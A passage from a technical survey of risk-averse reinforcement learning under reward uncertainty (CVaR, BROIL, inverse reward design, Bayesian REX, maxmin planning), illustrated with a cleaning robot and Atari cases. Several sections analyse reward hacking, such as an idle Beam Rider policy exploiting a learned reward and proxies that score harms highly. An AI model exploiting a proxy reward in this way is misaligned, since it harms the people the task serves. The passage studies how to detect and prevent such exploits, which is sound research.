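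The robot also tips out the pot at some other tail fractions and under other risk measures. For a tail fraction a from 0.2 to 1, cleaning has a CVaR of 80 − 12/a, which is below 50 whenever a is below 0.4. The entropic risk of cleaning at β = −0.05 is 48.6, so a robot using that measure tips out the pot too. Blending in the mean prevents this only if the mean has enough weight. Under RS-GAIL's combined score, the robot tips out the pot once λ, the weight on CVaR relative to the mean, exceeds 0.6.

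If the choice is between cleaning and knocking over the bin, caution has the opposite effect and prevents the harm. The risk-neutral robot knocks over the bin because that gives an average reward of 80, compared with 68 for cleaning. The risk-averse robot cleans because the worst fifth of outcomes averages 20 for cleaning and 0 for knocking over the bin.

When the robot has all three options, changing its risk aversion only changes whether it prefers the bin or the pot, and both make a mess. The bin has a CVaR of 100 − 20/a when the tail fraction a is at least 0.2, which is higher than both alternatives when a is above 0.4. Below 0.4, the pot has the highest CVaR. At exactly 0.4, all three policies have a CVaR of 50, so no tail fraction gives the robot a reason to prefer cleaning.

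### When low scores and harm coincide

A risk-averse agent rejects a harmful policy when that policy's worst proxy returns are lower than those of some harmless alternative. The agent does not compare true returns. Caution therefore protects people to the extent that harmful policies also tend to have bad proxy outcomes.

The low scores and the harm can occur in different episodes. The robot avoids the bin because the bin is empty on some days, and on those days the robot would have made no mess. If the bin were never empty, the bin's CVaR would be 100 and the robot would stop avoiding it. An owner who saw the robot leave the bin alone might wrongly conclude that it cared about the kitchen floor.

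When a policy does harm only rarely, the score in the harmful episodes themselves matters. Suppose that the robot can clean slowly and earn 60 for certain, or clean fast and earn 80, with a 10% chance of breaking a vase. The true value of a day with a broken vase is −200, so the true mean is 52 for fast cleaning and 60 for slow cleaning. What the robot does depends on how the proxy treats the breakage:

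| Proxy return on a day with a broken vase | Mean of fast cleaning | CVaR of fast cleaning | Risk-neutral choice | Risk-averse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, because the robot gets stuck in the shards | 72 | 40 | fast | slow |
| 80, because the proxy ignores vases | 80 | 80 | fast | fast |
| 100, because the shards count as dirt | 82 | 80 | fast | fast |

Caution helps only in the first case, where the accident also ruins the day's score. The proxy still overrates the accident by 200, but it ranks that day below the others, which is enough for this choice. In the last case, the adversary gives days with a broken vase a factor of 0, so the risk-averse robot gives them less weight than the risk-neutral robot does.

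Whether a risk-averse agent will be safe therefore depends on how its proxy reward scores the particular harms of concern. Collisions and falls often end an episode early and lose the agent most of its reward, so aleatoric caution tends to reduce them. It does not generally reduce harms that the designer forgot to include in the reward or that earn the agent extra reward.

### Robustness to model error

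CVaR has a reputation for giving protection against errors as well as bad luck, and there is a theorem behind it. Chow and colleagues proved that the CVaR of a policy equals its expected return under the worst permitted errors in the transition probabilities. In terms of rewards, the result is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(G) = \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[G], \qquad \delta_1\,\delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \frac{1}{a} \ \text{ along every trajectory}$$

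At each step t, the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors δ, changing the model P into a distorted model P̂. The product of the factors along a trajectory may not exceed 1/a. If the tail fraction a is 0.2, the adversary could make one bad transition five times as likely, or make one twice as likely and a later one two and a half times as likely. As Chow and colleagues put it, the worst cannot happen at every step. The theorem evaluates a given policy, so it is not affected by the flaw that Hau and colleagues later found in the recursion for choosing policies.

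Based on this result, Chow and colleagues proposed CVaR as a single framework for variable costs and model uncertainty. But the theorem covers uncertainty only in the transition probabilities, and the same reward function appears on both sides of the equation. Even for transitions, the protection is incomplete, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The theorem therefore covers events that are unlikely under the model, but not events that have zero probability under it.

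Modelling errors in the transitions is no substitute for modelling errors in the reward, even when the reward depends on the next state. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the expected reward for an action is then an average over the possible next states, so changing the transition probabilities changes it. The adversary can lower this average, but not below the lowest score that the proxy gives to any next state the model allows. If every way of tipping out the pot scores 50, the average stays at 50 whatever the transition probabilities are.

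Errors in the reward also have a simpler mathematical structure than errors in the transition probabilities. Because the expected return is linear in the reward, Grand-Clément can write the worst-case problem for a finite list of candidate reward functions as a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The expected return is generally not linear in the transition probabilities, and tractable methods for uncertain transitions usually need an extra assumption called rectangularity, under which the worst-case errors in each state can be chosen independently of those in other states. Treating reward errors as transition errors would therefore model the wrong kind of error and make the problem harder to solve.

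To guard against a wrong reward, the adversary must be able to change the reward. Suppose that the proxy r̂ could be wrong by up to ε(s, b) for taking action b in state s. The lowest possible expected return is then

$$\min_{|\Delta| \le \varepsilon} J(\pi, \hat r + \Delta) = J(\pi, \hat r) - \sum_{s,b} u_\pi(s,b)\,\varepsilon(s,b)$$

The agent incurs a penalty each time it takes an action whose reward is uncertain, no matter how predictable the outcome is. If the owners allow for an error of 100 in the score for tipping out a pot and none in the score for cleaning, tipping out a pot is worth −50, so the robot cleans instead.

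*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves a general version of this result. It shows that when the transitions are known, protecting against a set of reward errors is equivalent to adding a penalty on the policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) starts with commonly used penalties and derives the reward errors that each one guards against. These errors depend on the type of penalty, its strength and the reference policy from which it measures deviations. The paper also notes that earlier plots by Eysenbach and Levine suggest that a stronger penalty can reduce robustness, so adding a penalty does not guarantee robustness.

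Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let the adversary choose any reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy over the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. If the robot's reference policy is ordinary cleaning, which never involves the pot, its proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward, because it is correct for everything that happens on a cleaning day. The correlation does not limit rewards outside those states and actions, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily low. This rules out tipping out the pot, but it also rules out a harmless new way of cleaning. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove covers only policies that stay where the reference policy goes. In tests in five environments, they report better worst-case returns than an earlier method that trains on a single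 proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. That worst case is taken over correlated reward functions, which are what their method trains against.

### Making the reward a hidden part of the state

CVaR can account for reward uncertainty without a new formula if the reward function is itself random. At the start of each episode, a reward hypothesis θ is drawn from the reward posterior and stored in the state, hidden from the agent. The reward for a step becomes r(s, b, θ). Uncertainty about the reward is then uncertainty about a hidden part of the environment, and the return varies with θ as well as with chance events during the episode.

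Such models are common in research on agents that assist people. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies assistance games in which the reward parameters and starting state come from a joint distribution, and the assistant never observes the parameters. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) hides a person's reward parameters and biases from the assistant, which updates its beliefs about both from how the person responds to advice.

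With the hidden θ, each outcome is a pair consisting of a hypothesis and an episode, and the adversary can change the probability of both:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(G(\pi, R)) = \min_{\delta,\,\xi} \sum_{\theta}\sum_{\tau} p(\theta)\,\delta(\theta)\;p(\tau)\,\xi(\tau\,|\,\theta)\;G(\tau, \theta), \qquad \delta(\theta)\,\xi(\tau\,|\,\theta) \le \frac{1}{a}$$

The altered probabilities must again sum to 1, both across the hypotheses and across the episodes under each hypothesis. Rigter and colleagues derived this kind of decomposition for unknown transition functions with a known reward, and the same argument works for reward hypotheses. The adversary has one budget of 1/a, which it can use to make a bad hypothesis more likely, bad luck more likely, or both.

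Suppose the robot in the earlier example, which can clean or tip out the pot, gives probability q to the hypothesis that tipping out the pot is worth −50 and 1 − q to the hypothesis that it is worth 50. With a tail fraction of 0.2 and q = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of the bad hypothesis to 0.5. Tipping out the pot is then worth 0, so the robot cleans, which has a CVaR of 20. In general, tipping out the pot is worth 50 − 500q for q up to 0.2, so the robot cleans if q is above 0.06. If q is 0.05, it tips out the pot. If q is 0 because nobody thought of the harmful hypothesis, the adversary cannot raise its probability, and the robot faces the original problem.

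The objection is correct that CVaR of the return can protect against a wrong reward, but this requires changing the robot's objective from aleatoric CVaR to joint CVaR. Describing the reward as hidden does not by itself protect the algorithms for aleatoric risk, which keep one reward function throughout. They need the posterior as an input.

In the reformulation, it also matters whether the agent sees its rewards. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where one action always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent does not know which is which. If it never sees its rewards, the highest expected return it can guarantee is 5 with a discount factor of 0.9, which it gets by choosing at random each time. If it does see them, a single try reveals which action is better, and the guarantee rises to 9.5. An agent with a proxy usually does not see its true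 rewards, since the numbers it receives come from the proxy and contain no new evidence about θ. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a case in between, in which the agent learns the true reward function after some time. Until then, the agent's best policy trades off expected reward against keeping the ability to do well under a range of possible reward functions.

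Hiding θ also causes a practical problem. Static CVaR methods that track accumulated reward assume the agent knows how much reward it has collected. An agent that doesn't know θ doesn't know this, so it would have to keep a separate running total for each of its N hypotheses.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, observe that earlier work on risk measures in reinforcement learning dealt with a known reward and random transitions. Their method uses epistemic CVaR. Under that objective, cleaning is worth 68 whatever the robot believes about the pot, and the pot is worth at most 50, so the robot never tips it out. It may still choose the bin, which has an expected return of 80 if the proxy is right and −50 if it is wrong. At a tail fraction of 0.2, the robot leaves the bin alone only if it gives a probability of about 2%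 or more to the proxy being wrong.

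## How do algorithms hedge over which reward function is the true one?

The vacuuming robot leaves the kitchen bin alone only if it assigns some probability to its proxy being wrong. It therefore needs a reward posterior that includes other reward functions, and a way to find a policy that does acceptably well across them. Researchers have mostly worked on these two problems separately, so an agent can usually combine any method for producing the posterior with any method for hedging over it.

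### Where the reward posterior comes from

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated an expert's actions as evidence about the reward. They assumed that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. If r is the true reward function, the expert in state s takes action b with probability

$$P(b \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\kappa Q^*_r(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\kappa Q^*_r(s,b')}}$$

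Here Q\*(s, b) is the highest expected return achievable under r after taking b in s, and κ measures the expert's reliability. The expert acts at random when κ is 0 and almost never errs when κ is large. To get the posterior, the agent multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions together, then by the prior probability of r, and rescales the result.

Suppose a demonstrator reaches a fork and takes the long way around a patch of grass instead of the short way across it. The long way is worth 8 whether or not grass is harmful, while the short way is worth 10 if grass is harmless and 4 if it is harmful. With κ = 0.5, the demonstrator would take the long way with probability 0.27 if grass is harmless and 0.88 if it is harmful. An agent that started with even odds now assigns a probability of 77% to grass being harmful, and 91% after seeing the same choice again. If the demonstrator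 never comes near a pond, hypotheses that differ only about ponds make the same predictions, so their relative probabilities don't change from the prior.

The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so the agent samples from it with a Markov chain. The chain starts from some reward function, proposes a small change, and compares the posterior probabilities before and after. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, and accepts a change that halves it with probability one half. After many steps, the distribution of the reward functions it has visited approximates the posterior. Computing Q\* is the slow part, because each proposed reward function defines a new decision problem to solve. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the work by keeping the optimal policy for the current reward function and updating it only when a proposal makes some other action better.

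The designer must also choose a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no opinion about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states should have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior when a few goal states should have high rewards and the rest low ones. They plan with the posterior's mean reward function, which is all a risk-neutral agent needs, and do not use the posterior to make the agent cautious.

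Preferences are a cheaper kind of evidence. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which starts from recorded trajectories and a person's judgements about which of two is better. The probability of preferring trajectory j to trajectory i is

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid r) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(\tau_j)}}{e^{\kappa\, r(\tau_i)} + e^{\kappa\, r(\tau_j)}}$$

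where r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along τ. Computing this takes no planning. For Atari games, the method first trains a neural network that turns screen images into 64 features φ(s), then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum w·φ(s). The program adds up each trajectory's features once, after which testing a new set of weights takes a few multiplications. With 66 preference labels, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. For the same games, a single sample under Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor. The older likelihood still did better in small grid worlds when the demonstrations were optimal and there were more than five of them. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked.

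The same shortcut gives a policy's expected return under every sampled reward function at once, and Brown, Coleman and colleagues used it to look for reward hacking. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that never acts scores 0 but stays alive until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy they tested. The exploit could be detected from the lower tail, because the policy's value at risk for the worst 5% of hypotheses was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy.

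Value at risk was less reliable in Breakout. A policy trained on the single most probable reward function scored 401 points, about ten times as many as the best of the other policies, but its value at risk was −370. A policy that never releases the ball scored 0 and had a value at risk of 1.0, slightly better than the weakest trained policy. An agent choosing by value at risk would therefore have rejected the highest-scoring policy, probably because no demonstration had scored above 32 and so there was no evidence that hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. The researchers then added one run of the high-scoring policy to the rankings as better than all the demonstrations, and one run of the idle policy as worse. The high-scoring policy's value at risk rose to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

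### Reading a designed reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function has usually checked it in some particular environment. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used this to decide how far to trust each part of it. They assume that a designer tends to pick a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Let w be a candidate for the true weights and φ̃ the average feature totals that an agent collects when it optimises the proxy during training. Then

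$$P(w \mid \text{proxy}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\kappa\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int e^{\kappa\, w\cdot\phi(w')}\,dw'$$

The numerator is large when the proxy led to behaviour that w rates highly. Z(w) covers all the other proxies w' the designer could have written, where φ(w') is the feature totals each would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) stops the inference from favouring weights that rate every behaviour highly.

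In the paper's example, a robot designed to cross dirt and grass later encounters lava. The training map contains no lava, so the lava entries of φ̃ and of every φ(w') are zero. The lava weight thus drops out of the fraction and keeps its prior distribution, whatever value the designer gave it. If that prior is uniform from −1 to 1, the mean weight is 0 and a risk-neutral robot expects no penalty for crossing lava. A robot that plans for the bad samples, where the weight is near −1, goes around it.

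The same reasoning can keep a robot from exploiting the reward it was given. Suppose two sensors always agree during training and the designer attaches the reward to one of them. Only the sum of the sensors' weights affects the robot's behaviour in training, so the posterior remains uncertain about which sensor matters. When the sensors later disagree, the cautious robot heads for a target that both detect.

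Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the easier conditions, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it had only a noisy list of 50 numbers for each cell. The designer set rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted the proxy directly to 1,000 such lists, the robots using inverse reward design largely avoided the lava, even without a lava detector, while robots that took the proxy literally entered it more often. When the proxy instead used the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

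### The soft-robust objective and its linear program

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), by Brown and colleagues, takes a posterior from any of these methods and maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a\big(J(\pi,R)\big)$$

This is the soft-robust objective. The agent is risk-neutral when λ = 1 and considers only the tail of the posterior when λ = 0. In RS-GAIL's score, λ instead weights CVaR, so larger values mean more caution. Brown and colleagues included the mean because an agent that attends only to unlikely disasters can behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy road.

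For a posterior of N reward functions r₁ to r_N with probabilities p₁ to p_N, a computer can maximise the objective exactly with a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\quad & \lambda \sum_i p_i\, (r_i\cdot u) + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{a}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & z_i \ge \sigma - r_i\cdot u, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \qquad u \ge 0,\\
& \sum_b u(s',b) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,b} P(s'|s,b)\,u(s,b) \ \text{ for every } s'
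\end{aligned}$$

The program optimizes over occupancies u instead of policies. Its last constraint requires the expected visits to each state to equal the probability p₀ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Any u that satisfies this constraint is the occupancy of some policy. The product r_i·u is the expected return under hypothesis i, and z_i is its shortfall from the threshold σ. After solving the program, the agent recovers the policy by dividing each u(s, b) by the sum of u over all actions in s. The resulting policy may give several actions positive probability in the same state.

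The agent does not need to track its accumulated reward, which static CVaR over luck would require, because the expectation averages out the luck. Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. They contrast this with the two hours that Chow and colleagues needed for a grid of similar size with a known reward, though that method was meant to cover every tail fraction in one run.

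Brown and colleagues avoid value at risk because optimizing it is NP-hard, as Delage and Mannor (2010) showed. With three equally likely hypotheses and a tail fraction of 0.4, for example, value at risk is the second-lowest return. If policy A returns 0, 10 and 10 under the three hypotheses and policy B returns 10, 0 and 10, each has a value at risk of 10. Following each policy half of the time returns 5, 5 and 10, so the value at risk falls to 5. An algorithm that improves a policy gradually can therefore get stuck at A or B, and with thousands of hypotheses there are a huge number of ways to choose which ones the policy will do badly under. CVaR doesn't dip between the two policies, since it is about 1.7 for A and for B and 5 for the mixture. Other convex risk measures, such as entropic risk, can replace CVaR, but the linear program then becomes a general convex one. *A Unifying Lens on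 Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an entropic hedge for training language models on human feedback.

### Return or regret

Brown and colleagues give two ways to measure how well a policy does under a hypothesis. One is its expected return J(π, r). The other, which they call baseline regret, subtracts the demonstrator's expected return under the same hypothesis:

$$\psi(\pi, r) = J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_E, r)$$

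Higher is still better, since a positive value means the agent outperforms the demonstrator. In practice, π_E comes from the average features of the recorded demonstrations.

The two measures can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through six white cells, as the demonstrator did, or take a shortcut through two white cells and a red cell. Every cell has an unknown penalty.

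| Hypothesis | Probability | White cell | Red cell | Return of long way | Return of shortcut | Shortcut relative to demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is slightly worse | 0.90 | −1 | −2 | −6 | −4 | +2 |
| Red is much worse | 0.05 | −1 | −8 | −6 | −10 | −4 |
| All cells are costly | 0.05 | −4 | −5 | −24 | −13 | +11 |

At a tail fraction of 0.05, the CVaR of the return is −24 for the long way and −13 for the shortcut. The shortcut does better because every step is penalized in the worst case, so a short trip is best. It also has the better mean, so the robot takes it at any λ. When the robot uses regret instead, the long way scores 0 under every hypothesis. The shortcut has a CVaR of −4 and a mean of 2.15, so the robot takes it only if λ is above about 0.65. The demonstrator would also have incurred any penalty on white cells, so that penalty does not add to the regret of the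 long way.

The difference matters because demonstrations do not fix the zero point of a reward function. If trips have a fixed length, adding 5 to the reward for every step leaves the best policy unchanged, but it raises every return under that hypothesis and can move the hypothesis out of the tail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the same problem when planning for the worst sampled reward. If the features are shifted so that one of two actions has all-zero features, a worst-case planner picks that action unless the other is better under every sample. Shifting the features so that the other action has the zeros reverses the choice. They tried measuring rewards relative to the starting state, the average features from training and all available trajectories. The training average worked best in their preliminary tests, but they expected the best choice to depend on the situation.

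The scale of the reward functions raises a similar difficulty. Multiplying a reward function by ten does not change which policy is best for it, but it makes that hypothesis ten times as important in the tail. When BROIL learns rewards from demonstrations, it rescales every sampled weight vector to length 1. This makes the hypotheses comparable, but only by convention, since demonstrations contain no information about whether a bad outcome under one hypothesis would be worse than a bad outcome under another.

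### BROIL's two experiments

BROIL's first test uses a prior over reward functions and no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each state the manager can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution, which has a low mean but a tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions, used a discount factor of 0.95 and set the tail fraction to 0.01, so the tail was the worst 20 samples.

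| Weight λ | Policy found |
|---|---|
| 1 (mean only) | never replaces parts |
| Between 0 and 1 | sometimes replaces parts, more as λ falls |
| 0 (CVaR only) | replaces parts with some probability in states 2 and 3, and always in state 4 |

Small reductions in the mean return allowed large improvements in CVaR, because doing nothing is only slightly better on average but can be very costly for an old machine. The test shows that the program finds this trade-off for an assumed distribution of costs, but it does not establish whether a real factory's costs follow that distribution.

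In the second test, the agent sees one demonstration in a grid with white and red cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The demonstrator stays on white cells, which suggests that red cells are worse but doesn't show by how much. The demonstration does not cover the top right of the grid, where the quickest way out crosses red cells. The test uses a tail fraction of 0.05 and 2,000 reward functions sampled by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

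| Measure and weight | Behaviour in the top right |
|---|---|
| Return, λ = 0 | takes the shortcut through a red cell at the far right |
| Regret, λ = 0 | avoids red completely |
| Regret, larger λ | becomes more willing to take a shortcut |
| λ = 1 | takes the shortcut through red |

The policy for absolute return crosses red, like the robot in the small example, because its tail includes many hypotheses in which white cells are penalized too. It also departs from the demonstration in one state, because the researchers set κ to 10, which allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a much larger κ, it copies every demonstrated action. κ therefore affects which behavior counts as cautious, even though it seems to concern only inference.

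Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a risk-neutral method, and with LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning), a worst-case method by Syed and colleagues. The two baselines produced very random policies. The maximum entropy agent sometimes walked away from the exit, while LPAL avoided red but was often slow to leave because it tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals. The regret version of BROIL had a better mean and CVaR than either baseline.

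The comparison favours BROIL in two ways. First, it scores policies across the posterior that BROIL optimised for and LPAL does not use. Second, Brown and colleagues had to alter LPAL, which is normally told in advance whether each feature is good or bad. In their version the adversary can give a feature either sign, so it can penalise the agent for having more of a good feature than the demonstrator had. The agent's best response is then to match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly. The grid shows clearly how the choice of measure and weight changes behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how BROIL would compare with LPAL when the signs are known.

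### Policy gradients across hypotheses

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, so it cannot train a robot arm with continuous joint angles. PG-BROIL, the policy-gradient version by Javed and colleagues, needs neither. At each update, the agent runs its current policy and collects a batch of trajectories. It scores the same trajectories under each of the N reward hypotheses and averages the scores to estimate the expected returns v₁ to v_N. It then looks for the threshold σ that maximises the CVaR formula, which here is σ minus 1/a times the average shortfall of the returns below σ. As σ varies, this expression follows straight lines that bend only at the values v_i, so trying each v_i is enough to find the maximum. The agent then adjusts its policy in the direction

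$$\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(b_t|s_t) \sum_i p_i\, c_i\, A_i(s_t,b_t), \qquad c_i = \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{a}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma]$$

averaged over the trajectories. The advantage A_i measures how much better the chosen action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, according to hypothesis i. The indicator equals 1 if the policy does badly under hypothesis i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that four equally likely hypotheses give the current policy estimated returns of 12, 9, 5 and 2. With a tail fraction of 0.4, trying these values for σ gives −0.5, 2.1, 3.1 and 2. The largest result is at σ = 5, so the threshold is 5. If λ is 0.5, the multiplier c is 0.5 + 0.5/0.4 = 1.75 for the hypotheses with returns of 5 and 2, and 0.5 for the other two. The agent still tries to improve under all four hypotheses, but gives 3.5 times as much weight to the two with the lowest returns. As the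 policy improves, other hypotheses may become the worst ones, and the multipliers change. With λ = 1, every multiplier is 1, and the method becomes ordinary policy-gradient training on the mean reward.

PG-BROIL uses data much more efficiently than the policy gradient for aleatoric CVaR, which learns only from its worst episodes. PG-BROIL's tail consists of reward hypotheses rather than episodes, so it can use every trajectory to estimate the policy's return under each hypothesis. It needs more computation, because it must evaluate each trajectory N times, once per hypothesis, but the agent collects no extra experience.

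Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable when λ was close to 0, and they suspected that the indicator's abruptness was the cause. In the example, the formula also overweights the hypothesis with return 5, counting all of its probability when only 60% of it belongs in the worst 40% of cases. This hardly matters with thousands of samples but can distort the gradient when there are only a few. Replacing CVaR with entropic risk, which has no threshold, gave similar results.

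### Planning for the worst hypothesis

Maxmin planning does without probabilities altogether and chooses the policy whose worst expected return is highest:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, r)$$

The set 𝓡 contains every reward function that the designer wants to guard against. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a suitable 𝓡, maxmin is a linear case of a wider class of robust problems. Liu and colleagues let an adversary choose any reward function correlated with the proxy. They also give a version restricted to linear rewards, which is easier to solve and interpret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used maxmin in Lavaland, taking the sampled reward functions as 𝓡.

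Maxmin is often criticized as too conservative, because a single improbable hypothesis can determine the policy. Suppose that crossing a new road surface gains 10 under 1,999 of 2,000 sampled reward functions and loses 500 under the other one. A maxmin agent refuses to cross. A CVaR agent with a tail fraction of 0.05 crosses, because the worst 100 samples average a gain of 4.9. With a tail fraction of 0.01, it refuses, because the worst 20 average a loss of 15.5. The tail fraction lets the designer set how improbable a danger must be before the agent may accept it, and maxmin has no such setting.

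Maxmin over samples also depends on how many samples are drawn. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.001 has a 9.5% chance of appearing among 100 independent samples and is almost certain to appear among 10,000. An agent that draws more samples is therefore more cautious, even though it has learned nothing new. CVaR, by contrast, converges as the number of samples grows.

Defenders can reply that the probabilities may be unreliable. Where demonstrations contain no evidence, the posterior equals the prior, and a prior chosen for convenience is a weak reason to accept a serious danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning against one worst reward function for the whole trajectory with planning against a possibly different one at each step. The step-by-step rule is more pessimistic because it can combine the lowest rewards from several hypotheses, and it was substantially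 more robust. They attribute this to the samples covering the posterior sparsely. The whole-trajectory rule protected the robot only if a single sample assigned low reward to every dangerous terrain, whereas the step-by-step rule needed only one sample for each terrain that assigned it low reward.

They acknowledged that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid lava but also an unexpected pot of gold. CVaR reduces this problem only to the extent that the posterior gives more probability to reward functions under which the unfamiliar thing is good, and for terrain that nobody has demonstrated, it often doesn't. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights, which would also rule out the gold.

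### Reward functions that the posterior leaves out

One can work out exactly which reward functions an epistemic CVaR agent protects against. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the worst-case form of CVaR becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a\big(J(\pi,R)\big) = \min_q\ J\Big(\pi,\ \sum_i q_i r_i\Big), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{a}, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

The agent guards against weighted averages of its reward hypotheses, with a cap on each weight. With 2,000 equally likely samples and a tail fraction of 0.05, the cap is 1%. The policy's true expected return is guaranteed to be at least its CVaR only if the true reward function is one of these averages. If none of the hypotheses includes vases, none of the averages does either, so lowering the tail fraction won't make the agent take vases into account.

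The true reward can be missing from the candidates because the features cannot express it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. The true reward is unlikely to be a weighted sum of these values, so no amount of inference over such sums is likely to find it. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a distribution over rewards together with the distribution of returns. It claims to recover a reward distribution that is compatible with the demonstrations under its chosen prior and family of distributions, but not the true reward.

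A wrong model of the demonstrator can also push the true reward out of the tail. In the fork example, if grass is harmful but a hurried demonstrator cuts across it three times, the agent attributes this to the reward rather than the hurry, and its probability that grass is harmful falls from 50% to 0.4%. At a tail fraction of 0.05, the short way has a CVaR of about 9.5, compared with 8 for the long way, so the agent crosses the grass too. More demonstrations from the same person would make it more confident that grass is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is similarly simple and does not allow for systematic biases.

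Researchers can check how well a posterior covers the true reward only in simulation, where the true reward is known. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often the true reward of a state lies within the posterior's 90% interval in random grid worlds. It also trains policies to maximise CVaR across the posterior with a tail fraction of 0.1, and these come close to policies from ValueWalk, which the paper uses as its standard. The policy that is optimal for the true reward scores poorly under the posterior, especially on CVaR. As with the Breakout player, a cautious agent may fail to recognise the best policy even when the true reward is among its hypotheses.

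One way to address missing hypotheses is to enlarge the hypothesis space. Lavaland's harder condition did this by using raw observations, so that some combination of the 50 numbers could represent a dislike of lava that the designer had never thought of. Brown and colleagues suggest Bayesian techniques that limit the damage from a bad prior. But enlarging the space adds hypotheses under which unfamiliar things are harmful, so the agent avoids more of them, including the good ones.

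The agent can also ask the designer follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected to be essential. In the Breakout test, two extra rankings were enough to correct the evaluation of both policies. This was a favourable case, because the researchers already knew which two policies the posterior was wrong about and ranked them correctly. The agent also needs features that capture the reasons for the answers. If a person ranks a run lower because of a broken vase and no feature responds to vases, the agent can only attribute the low ranking to something else that happened in the same run.

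The reference policy of Liu and colleagues keeps the agent close to known behaviour, which gives protection without anyone having to name the missing feature. It also rules out harmless new methods. BROIL's regret measure gives weaker protection because it compares the agent with the demonstrator only under the sampled reward functions. If none of those functions includes the vases, a shortcut through them still carries no penalty. Brown and colleagues write that BROIL does not guarantee safety and is robust only to the uncertainty in the agent's learned representation of the reward.

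## How do the optimal policies differ in form?

BROIL's policy for the ageing factory machine replaced parts with some probability and did not depend on the past. The algorithms for static CVaR track the accumulated reward and do not need to randomise. The policies differ because epistemic CVaR depends only on a policy's expected return under each hypothesis, while aleatoric and joint CVaR depend on the whole distribution of returns.

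### Memory

A policy with memory can respond to everything that has happened in the episode, whereas a memoryless one sees only the current state. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and never observes the true reward, memory cannot improve its expected returns. To see why, take the occupancy u of any policy with memory and turn it into a memoryless policy, as BROIL does:

$$\pi(b|s) = \frac{u(s,b)}{x(s)}, \qquad x(s) = \sum_b u(s,b)$$

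BROIL's constraint on visits holds whether or not the original policy has memory, so

$$x(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_s x(s) \sum_b \pi(b|s)\,P(s'|s,b)$$

The memoryless policy's own visits satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy, which gives them the same expected return under every reward function. Godbout and Durand recall the standard result that a memoryless policy can always maximise the expected return for one known reward function. The argument above covers all the hypotheses at once, so it also applies to epistemic CVaR, the soft-robust objective and maxmin.

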